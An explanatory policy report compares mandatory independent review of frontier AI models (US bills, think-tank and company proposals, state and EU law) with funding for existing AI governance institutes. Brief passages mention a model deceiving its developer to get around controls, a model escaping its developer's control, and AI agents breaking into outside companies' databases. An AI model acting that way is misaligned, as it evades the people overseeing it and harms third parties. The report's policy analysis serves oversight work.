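# Mandatory independent review of AI versus funding for existing AI governance institutes

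## What are the two routes, and how did they come to be set against each other?

AI governance covers the laws, public bodies and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A frontier model's developer, the company or body that trains it and decides on its release, has usually also been the main judge of whether it was safe to release. Governments that want someone else to assess these models have two broad options. They can impose mandatory review, a legally required assessment by someone other than the developer, sometimes with a power to order a pause. Or they can fund the institutes and consortia that already test and study models by agreement with developers.

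One proposal for mandatory review is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. Developers of the largest models would have to join and give the department whatever it needed, possibly including the training data and the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that make up the model). A developer that didn't join could not release its model, and would owe at least $1 million for every day it broke the rule.

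The other route is to fund government AI institutes, public bodies that test and study AI models, usually without power to compel or block developers. The US Commerce Department runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). Britain has the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. A legislature votes the money, the institute hires researchers and buys computing time, and the researchers ask a developer for access to a model. The developer can refuse. If it agrees and the tests find something alarming, the developer still decides whether to release the model. A larger budget pays for more and better tests but doesn't change who makes that decision.

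### The working vocabulary

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon. An audit is a wider check of whether a developer's safety and security practices meet a stated standard, and it may include evaluations. The standard is often the developer's own safety framework, a written policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches given levels of capability. One draft federal bill would require these frameworks to cover cybersecurity for model weights, internal governance, and decisions about internal use and release, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

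A developer with a weak framework can pass an audit that only checks whether it followed that framework. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, has two layers of review. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an outside auditor annually to check whether they had followed their frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check a developer's safety claims and practices. The IVO would judge whether the framework itself was good enough.

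Both bills identify the models they cover by a compute threshold, set at 10^26 operations used in training. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, gave the usual reasoning in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which says that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the model will be. The proxy becomes less accurate as training becomes more efficient, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Both bills make it hard to adjust the threshold in response. Under the FRONTIER Act the responsible official could raise it but not lower it, and under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, describes another bill that has no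 fixed number and would cover any model that performs highly on tasks posing serious risks to national security or public safety. A government board would have to work out how to test for that.

A model can do harm during training, internal use or public release. Internal use begins when the developer's own staff put the model to work inside the company, perhaps months before outsiders see it. Public release gives customers access or, in the case of an open model, gives everyone the weights. A pause is a halt to training, use or release for a set time or until a condition is met, and people who argue about "a pause" often mean different ones. The prohibition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies only to release outside the developer's custody. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development, release or internal use after finding that the activity presents an imminent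 catastrophic risk.

### The open letter of March 2023

The subject became famous through a call to pause AI training. On 22 March 2023 FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since collected 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. FLI's staff had drafted the letter in consultation with researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. FLI explained in its FAQs that the pause would not cover other AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

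The signatories drew on *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement OpenAI had published earlier that year about AI systems "generally smarter than humans". In it, the company wrote that developers might "at some point" need an outside review before they began training a new system. The signatories replied in their letter, "We agree. That point is now."

In the sentence just before the one FLI quoted, OpenAI said it was important for efforts like its own to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, without the qualifier "at some point." So OpenAI already accepted outside checks before release, at least in principle, and left checks before training for later. The signatories wanted checks before training immediately, and they wanted the state involved. OpenAI had not specified who would do the reviewing or whether a law should require it, and when it discussed limiting the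 growth of training compute, it meant limits that developers would agree to.

The rest of the letter is closer to a legislative program. FLI and its co-signatories wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. FLI never treated outside review and public money as mutually exclusive. The letter requested "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem" and "robust public funding for technical AI safety research" in the same sentence. Three weeks later, FLI expanded the list into seven recommendations in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which included making certification by accredited outside auditors a condition of deploying high-risk systems, expanding funding for safety research, and setting up national AI agencies.

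The letter called for money for research, though. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI existed in March 2023, so nobody could yet propose funding them instead of passing a law. That became possible once governments had set up voluntary testing. Six months after the letter, FLI reported (2023) that the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, while the US Congress had held hearings. CAISI, the US testing center, developed inside the Commerce Department without its own statute. By August 2026, the White House also had a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, under Executive Order 14409. Senator Mark Warner and four colleagues complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

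In that setting, anyone who proposes a binding law implies that the voluntary arrangement falls short, and anyone who doubts the law can propose giving the institutes more staff instead. The rivalry seems to come more from this sequence of events, and from scarce legislative time, than from the ideas themselves. People drafting bills have tended to ignore the rivalry. The June 2026 draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* has both a section on CAISI and a subtitle covering independent verification. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes legislation that would write CAISI into law and have it license the IVOs.

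OpenAI also changed its position. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and an evaluation gate before deployment, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). OpenAI had already placed independent audits before release in 2023, but it was now willing to have a law require a check at that stage. Within days, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. But at the end of the month, after President Trump met AI executives at the White House, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*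 (2026).

### Four questions inside one

The choice between "review" and "funding" combines at least four questions: who reviews, who pays, whether taking part is compulsory, and whether the reviewer can stop anything. The table gives typical answers for four kinds of body. One of these is the consortium, whose members are companies, universities or nonprofits that together develop shared tests, standards or research.

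| Body | Who reviews? | Who pays? | Is taking part compulsory? | Can the reviewer stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | Public officials | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Yes | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |
| Licensed private auditor (an IVO under the FRONTIER Act) | A private body with a government licence | The developer | Yes, for the largest developers | No, but it must alert an official who can |
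| Government AI institute (CAISI, UK AISI) | Public technical staff | Taxpayers | Usually not | Usually not |
| Industry consortium | Members, or experts they appoint | Members, sometimes with grants | No | Only if members have agreed to it |

Actual proposals don't fit neatly into these rows, because a law can make testing compulsory without giving the government the power to block a release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to go through the government before releasing a model, as a licensing scheme would, but it sets no pass mark. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that did terribly in the tests. The bill King & Spalding describes has the same gap by design. Developers would have to let the government test their models, but the director of the National Security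 Agency would only share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions".

Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and only the Secretary could order a suspension. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the Act as still "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers.

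The power to stop AI work does not strictly require a government either. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer pauses certain work whenever its model fails a set of evaluations, other developers hear of the dangerous capability and pause related work, and all of them resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In the loosest version, only public pressure holds developers to the scheme. In a firmer version, developers agree collectively to pause under set conditions, and in another, a single auditor evaluates several developers' models.

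Who pays for review can affect the risk of capture, in which a reviewer serves the interests of those it reviews, or of those who control it, instead of its public purpose. An IVO would be paid by the developers it reviews. The FRONTIER Act would have regulators set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licence of an IVO whose independence from the AI industry was compromised. An institute depends on a government, which may have its own reasons to want a model released or held back. A bill can also make review compulsory without funding it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes no appropriation and only requires the Energy Secretary to recommend, within 360 days, what a permanent regime would need, including extra funding.

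### The short case for each route

Supporters of mandatory review argue mainly from incentives. A developer in a race gains by releasing early and bears only part of the harm if the model proves dangerous. FLI suspected, in its 2023 FAQs, that the leading labs would themselves like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. A rule that binds them all at once would keep any one lab from losing ground by waiting. Supporters also argue that voluntary access lasts only as long as it suits the developer, and that developers are most likely to refuse when they have something to hide. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that if Silicon Valley is right that its systems could surpass human intelligence, Congress has to get serious about federal oversight. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk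 Evaluation Act* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with extinction risk from AI, puts more weight on building institutions. It argues that the testing program would give the government a foundation for later governance and a way to keep track of a fast-changing field.

The argument for funding begins with how little anyone can yet measure. Someone has to develop a meaningful test before a law can require models to pass it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes the present state as "flying blind", with the public reliant on what developers choose to disclose and only a few independent labs "chipping away" at the problem. The article also favors IVOs. Even the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's stated purpose is to gather empirical data on which Congress could base later regulation. An institute with a bigger budget can start gathering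 that data without waiting for new legal powers, and can rewrite its tests when a new kind of model appears. Engineers may also talk more freely to a tester who cannot fine their employer.

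## How would a mandatory independent review work?

A law that requires review has to specify which developers it covers, what starts a review, what the reviewer may see, what counts as a pass, how long the reviewer has, and what happens after a failure. Four US proposals from the summer of 2026 differ on these points, and each leaves some open.

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for comment on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Under the draft, CAISI's director would have licensed the IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and does not mention CAISI. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the bill on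 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The other three designs are policy papers without bill text. Mike Sexton (2026) argued for mandatory vetting before release in *Check Before Launch*, an August paper for the center-left think tank Third Way. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* the same month. Under ARI's design, government examiners would review developers from the start, and licensed private reviewers might join them later. The fourth design is OpenAI's, from 2 June. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) annotated it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*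 for the Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank.

| Step | FRONTIER Act | Sexton, for Third Way | ARI | OpenAI, from Khan's markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo review? | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Any developer releasing a frontier model in the US, defined by training volume and capability | Developers with a model of at least 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs in the past year | Developers of the most capable models; threshold left open |
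| What starts a review? | The calendar (at least every six months), or a change in risk | A planned release | The calendar, an incident or a whistleblower | A planned public release |
| Who reviews? | A licensed IVO that the developer hires | CAISI or IVOs | Government examiners, perhaps with IVOs later | CAISI, plus a yearly private audit |
| What can the reviewer see? | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as "reasonably necessary" | Not specified, though agencies would contribute classified information | Models and safety practices | The model and its safeguards, with classified data from agencies |
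| What is the standard? | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The model must be "safe to release" | Federal minimum standards that may rise but not fall | No pass mark |
| What if the review is late? | Release does not wait for it | Not specified | Not specified | The developer may release without penalty |
| What follows a failure? | Recommended fixes; for an imminent catastrophic risk, a report to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours and a possible emergency order | No release | Penalties, or an emergency order to halt or recall the model | Recommendations, which the developer must answer in public |
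| How can the developer appeal? | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court | Not specified, but blocks should be temporary and reversible where possible | The government must go to court within 72 hours or the order lapses | No block to appeal |

### Coverage and timing

*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would need an IVO. Because the FRONTIER Act requires both high revenue and high spending, a lab that had spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would not need the IVO review or the yearly audit, unless an affiliate had the revenue. It would only have to report incidents, and publish a risk report if it released a model. Such a lab could plausibly exist, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that does not prioritize outside customers. The gap is odd because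 the bill otherwise addresses internal use. ARI's test has no revenue condition, so it would cover such a lab.

ARI would also have the regulator update the compute threshold on a fixed schedule to keep up with more efficient training, and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

The IVO review would start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have a year to hire an IVO, starting on the day the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on a client. The requirement would never take effect if no IVO qualified. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first such licence came at the end of September 2027, developers would have until the end of September 2028.

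*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists what the Under Secretary would have to do in the meantime, including setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks and building confidential channels for incident reports. The bill creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions. The only money it raises for the office is a registration fee, set to cover the cost of running the register.

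### The decision that nobody has to make

Sexton mainly criticizes the FRONTIER Act for never requiring anyone, in government or at an IVO, to decide before a model's release whether to block it. The Act's text confirms this. An IVO assesses the developer's framework and practices on a schedule that the IVO largely sets. The developer must publish a report on a new model's risks, but can wait until the day it releases the model. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether to release a model, so the decision remains with the developer.

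The Commerce Secretary could stop a model before release, since emergency orders can cover development and internal use. But the Secretary could issue one only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and no one would have to check a particular model for such a risk by a set date.

An IVO with continuous access would probably examine a major new model before launch anyway. If it concluded that new capabilities had invalidated an earlier favorable finding, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. The problem is that the model would still launch if the IVO had not reached a judgment by launch day. Sexton's plan would require a favorable judgment first.

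Sexton doesn't choose between CAISI and IVOs as the judge, or say what a model must do to count as safe. Sexton also denies wanting to give the government a "standing veto", but a rule that keeps failed models off the market comes close to one if CAISI is the judge. Sexton answers that the veto already exists in practice, since the government used an export control directive in June 2026 to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and a formal process would at least require reasons for such a decision.

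### What access can establish

A review can prove more when the reviewer has more access to the model. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These range from black-box access, where the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, to white-box access, where the auditor can also inspect the weights and everything else inside the model.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can establish | What it cannot rule out |
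|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with some safety filters switched off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
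| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; all relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips themselves; surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

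In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 with some investment. With much more investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

These levels make a thorough check before every release difficult. A test that lasts a few weeks can only reach AAL-1, where the auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it. AAL-2 takes months, and Sexton notes that new frontier models also arrive every few months, so a review at that depth could easily last until the model's successor was ready. A standing review of the company, plus a short test of each new model, is probably more practical. The FRONTIER Act includes the standing review but not the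 test, while OpenAI's plan focuses mostly on the test.

Another reason to review the whole company is that an auditor can be right about the model it examined but wrong about the developer, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For instance, the public version of a model may be well controlled while staff use an internal version with wider permissions and weaker filters. A developer may also make its product riskier after the audit by connecting the model to a new tool or loosening a filter, even though the model itself stays the same.

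The access clause in the FRONTIER Act seems broad enough for AAL-2 and perhaps for AAL-3. A developer could still dispute what is "reasonably necessary", and it could impose security rules on the IVO, but only narrow ones to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any serious limit on its access. Payment is a bigger obstacle to AAL-3, because Brundage and colleagues say the money must come from someone other than the company under audit, and under the bill the developer hires the IVO. ARI would have developers pay into a fund, run by the regulator, that pays the reviewers. This comes closer to meeting the AAL-3 condition, although the money still comes from developers.

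### What would a model have to pass?

Even an auditor with full access needs standards to judge a developer against. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing regulations contain few substantive ones. Most only require a developer to have a safety policy, and some say little about what it should contain. Auditors also lack generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough to use.

The FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit test is meant to fill this gap. Under the test, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also happen in one of a few specified ways, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

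On the simplest reading, a model passes if its expected benefits are greater than the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Many people would object to that result, especially those who would bear the loss without sharing much of the benefit. The test also allows more risk as a model becomes more useful, and the most useful models may well be the most dangerous. Nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe with any precision, so two competent reviewers could disagree about it by a factor of a hundred.

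The bill leaves the choice of method to the IVOs. Each applicant for a licence would submit its own benchmarks and metrics, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, counts this as a strength because the tests can change as models do, without Congress rewriting technical standards. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards turn into box-ticking, while loose ones let developers shop for a friendly auditor.

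The bill contains one strong deterrent to IVOs going easy on developers. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have lacked adequate safeguards. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix, which the developer then failed to make. That gives an IVO good reason to put its doubts in writing. But inadequate safeguards may not be discovered until something has gone wrong.

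ARI splits the job in two. Checking that a developer follows its own framework is a technical matter, which the government could eventually delegate. Judging whether the framework is good enough would always stay with the government. The regulator would set minimum standards for five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- AI that automates AI research
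- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

At each revision the regulator could adopt stronger measures that some developer had shown to be feasible, and it could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. This rule makes it clearer than the cost-benefit test does who sets the standard. The first standards would still have to come from current practice, which is limited in some areas.

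Khan makes that point about OpenAI's framework, whose central concerns include loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed way to measure either. CAISI would develop the methods together with the companies it would measure. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, and proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text.

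### When the reviewer is late

OpenAI's framework would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's public release, with a deadline set in law. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the requirement's effect would depend on CAISI's capacity.

Suppose CAISI can finish 12 evaluations a year and developers submit 30 models. The other 18 would be released untested, so the mandatory review would reach only 40 percent of the models it was meant to cover. Doubling the staff might raise that to 80 percent, while a budget cut would weaken the law without anyone voting to amend it. Khan points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Developers could overload CAISI, deliberately or not, by submitting many versions at once.

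The deadline in OpenAI's rule prevents an understaffed agency from holding back a safe and useful model for months because nobody has tested it. Sexton, who favors mandatory vetting, concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A legislature therefore has to choose between letting models ship automatically when a review is late, which leaves the risk with the public, and making them wait, which delays developers and their customers.

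Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic approval, or enough funding to keep up with the number of evaluations. An extension would help with a temporary backlog, but if submissions kept exceeding capacity, it would only postpone the same choice. Sexton puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. Khan thinks that even with about $100 million, CAISI would be short of experts and secure facilities for classified work rather than computing power, because running tests takes far less computing power than training a model.

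### Stopping a model, and appealing

An unfavorable report from an IVO would not by itself force a developer to stop anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 14 days to say what it had done or planned to do about the recommended fixes. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether that was enough, and a report on the exchange would reach the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original findings. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for denying access or failing to file these responses. It sets no specific fine for rejecting the IVO's advice, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some fixes compulsory.

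Only the Commerce Secretary could order a halt, and the order could be limited to part of a model's training or use. The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Violating an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

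The trigger is less strict than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a risk can be present long before any harm is close. The Secretary could read this definition narrowly or broadly, depending on how cautious they are. However, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on these grounds.

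A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide and would have to show adequate evidence, but could appoint the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, no court could intervene until the Secretary issued a final order. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days.

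ARI would bring in a judge much sooner. Its emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This would better protect developers against a politically motivated order, but the government would have to assemble a technical case in three days, which seems feasible only if its examiners already know the model well.

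OpenAI's framework includes no power to stop a model. But Khan notes that eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed the tests.

### One model under two of the designs

Suppose a very large developer finishes training a model called Heron on 1 February 2029 and plans to release it on 2 April. Nobody has noticed that, with the right prompting, Heron gives real help in making a dangerous pathogen.

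Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's IVO filed its last regular report on 15 January and found the safeguards adequate. The next is due by mid-July. The IVO may examine Heron in February or March, but it doesn't have to reach a verdict. On 2 April the developer publishes its risk report and releases the model. On 20 April the IVO finds the flaw and concludes that the risk is imminent. It has until 23 April to alert the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary issues a provisional order on 24 April, and Heron comes off the market 22 days after release.

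On 4 May, the last possible day, the developer asks for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide by 3 June. The provisional order would lapse on 8 June, so on 5 June the Secretary issues a final order, which runs until 3 September. The developer can now go to court, six weeks after it had to withdraw the model.

Now suppose Congress adopts OpenAI's framework and sets a 60-day deadline for evaluations. The developer submits Heron on 1 February, so CAISI has until 2 April. If CAISI has enough staff, it finds the flaw on 20 March and recommends a fix. A sensible developer would probably delay the release, but the framework lets it release Heron on 2 April anyway, as long as it publishes the findings and its response. If CAISI is busy with other models and only starts on 20 March, the developer releases Heron before the evaluation is finished. When someone finds the flaw on 20 April, CAISI can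 publish a warning, but it cannot withdraw the model.

Under OpenAI's plan, the flaw might be discovered a month earlier, but nobody outside the company could act on it. The FRONTIER Act would let someone outside the company act, though they might not learn of the flaw in time. Sexton's version would hold Heron back on 2 April until a reviewer cleared it, which would help only if the reviewer found the flaw.

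### Public or private reviewers?

The case for public reviewers is strongest while there are few developers. Khan explains that governments license private assessors when there is too much work for officials to do themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so that reason is weak, and a government team might be quicker to set up than a new profession. Public reviewers also don't depend on a developer's fees, and they can use classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks more easily than a private firm.

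Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough specialists, or adapt quickly enough to new kinds of model. Khan partly agrees, noting that special hiring powers speed up recruitment but don't close the pay gap with industry. A public reviewer also works for politicians, and Sexton fears that a White House with formal control over releases could use that control for reasons other than safety.

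Private reviewers could pay higher salaries and compete on the quality of their methods. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the start of a competitive market in verification. Brundage and colleagues also favor a mostly private system under public supervision, partly because it spreads power over AI among more institutions.

One objection is that a developer would choose its own IVO and could replace a strict one. The FRONTIER Act would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except in cases of death or serious injury where clear and convincing evidence showed willful misconduct. Without any protection, a small auditing firm might refuse the riskiest clients because it could never pay for a disaster. But Brundage and colleagues want any protection to be narrow, and ARI would remove it once the public depended on the IVO's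 work. The Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to stop a model, so the process would not be as insulated from politics as promised.

Under ARI's plan, the government would do all the reviewing at first, and private examiners (IVOs) would be added only where enough qualified firms exist. Later, each developer would face both a government examiner and an IVO of its choice in each area of risk. In the last phase, two IVOs would do reviews, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, and public examiners would keep a share of the work. ARI would also limit how much of an IVO's income could come from one developer.

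This order looks safer because it would work even if a market for IVOs never developed. But it requires the government to hire, from the start, the specialists that Brundage and colleagues doubt it can attract.

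## What does the law already require?

While Congress has debated these designs, three US states and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted a third law. All three state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank.

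The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can choose to sign a code of practice that sets out in detail one way to meet those duties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
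| Who is covered? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds | Frontier developers | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or of others that the Commission designates |
| What must they disclose? | A public safety framework and a public report on each new frontier model | Much the same as in California | A safety framework, among other disclosures | Under the code, a framework and a report on each model, both sent to the Commission |
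| How fast must they report serious incidents? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | The law requires reports of critical safety incidents | Without undue delay; under the code, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Must an outsider check? | No | No | Yes, through an independent audit | Usually, for developers that follow the code |
| Does release need approval? | No | No | No | No, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn |

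In California, the developer of Heron, the imaginary model with an undetected pathogen flaw, would have to publish a report by release day summarizing its risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. No state official would have to read the report before launch. Once someone found the flaw on 20 April, the attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer had misled the public or broken its own framework, but could not use SB 53 to take Heron off the market. The European Commission could act against the model itself, though probably only after the release.

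New York came closer to restricting which models developers can release. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and made the law more like California's.

### What developers have to disclose

SB 53 lists the topics that a safety framework must address but leaves most of the content to the developer. The topics include reviewing risk assessments before release or extensive internal use, using third parties to assess risks, and securing the weights of unreleased models, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2025). The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Developers have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.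 So a developer could apparently comply by explaining that it makes little use of outside assessors.

SB 53 defines the risks it covers narrowly. It uses the same thresholds for casualties and property damage as the later FRONTIER Act. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm the model did not materially contribute to.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes published promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A promise to run a specific test before every release is easier to break than a promise of "appropriate testing," and a violation is easier to prove. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, the maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover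 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that would be $600 million.

Large developers in California must also report on models that the public has never seen. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU duties, by contrast, depend mainly on whether a developer places a model on the European market. But the EU code gives officials more detail about the models it covers, because signatories send the Commission their full frameworks and model reports. They publish summaries only where that would help to manage the risks. Californians can read what their state's developers publish, but have to rely on the developers' choices about what to include.

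SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of "critical safety incidents", which generally must have caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into an outside company's database and copied customer records, but nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer, the developer would probably not have to report it. This gap is odd, given that such break-ins were among the most prominent AI incidents of 2026.

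### Where an outsider has to check

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. The EU code instead requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. While qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exception means a developer can lawfully proceed without one.

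An Illinois auditor might find that staff skipped steps in the framework but miss that Heron helps with pathogens. An EU evaluator might find the pathogen problem but have no reason to look at how staff use a more powerful model inside the company.

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The EU law is the only one of the four that gives a regulator clear power over the model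 itself, but the Commission has to decide to use that power, and developers don't need a favorable verdict before they release a model.

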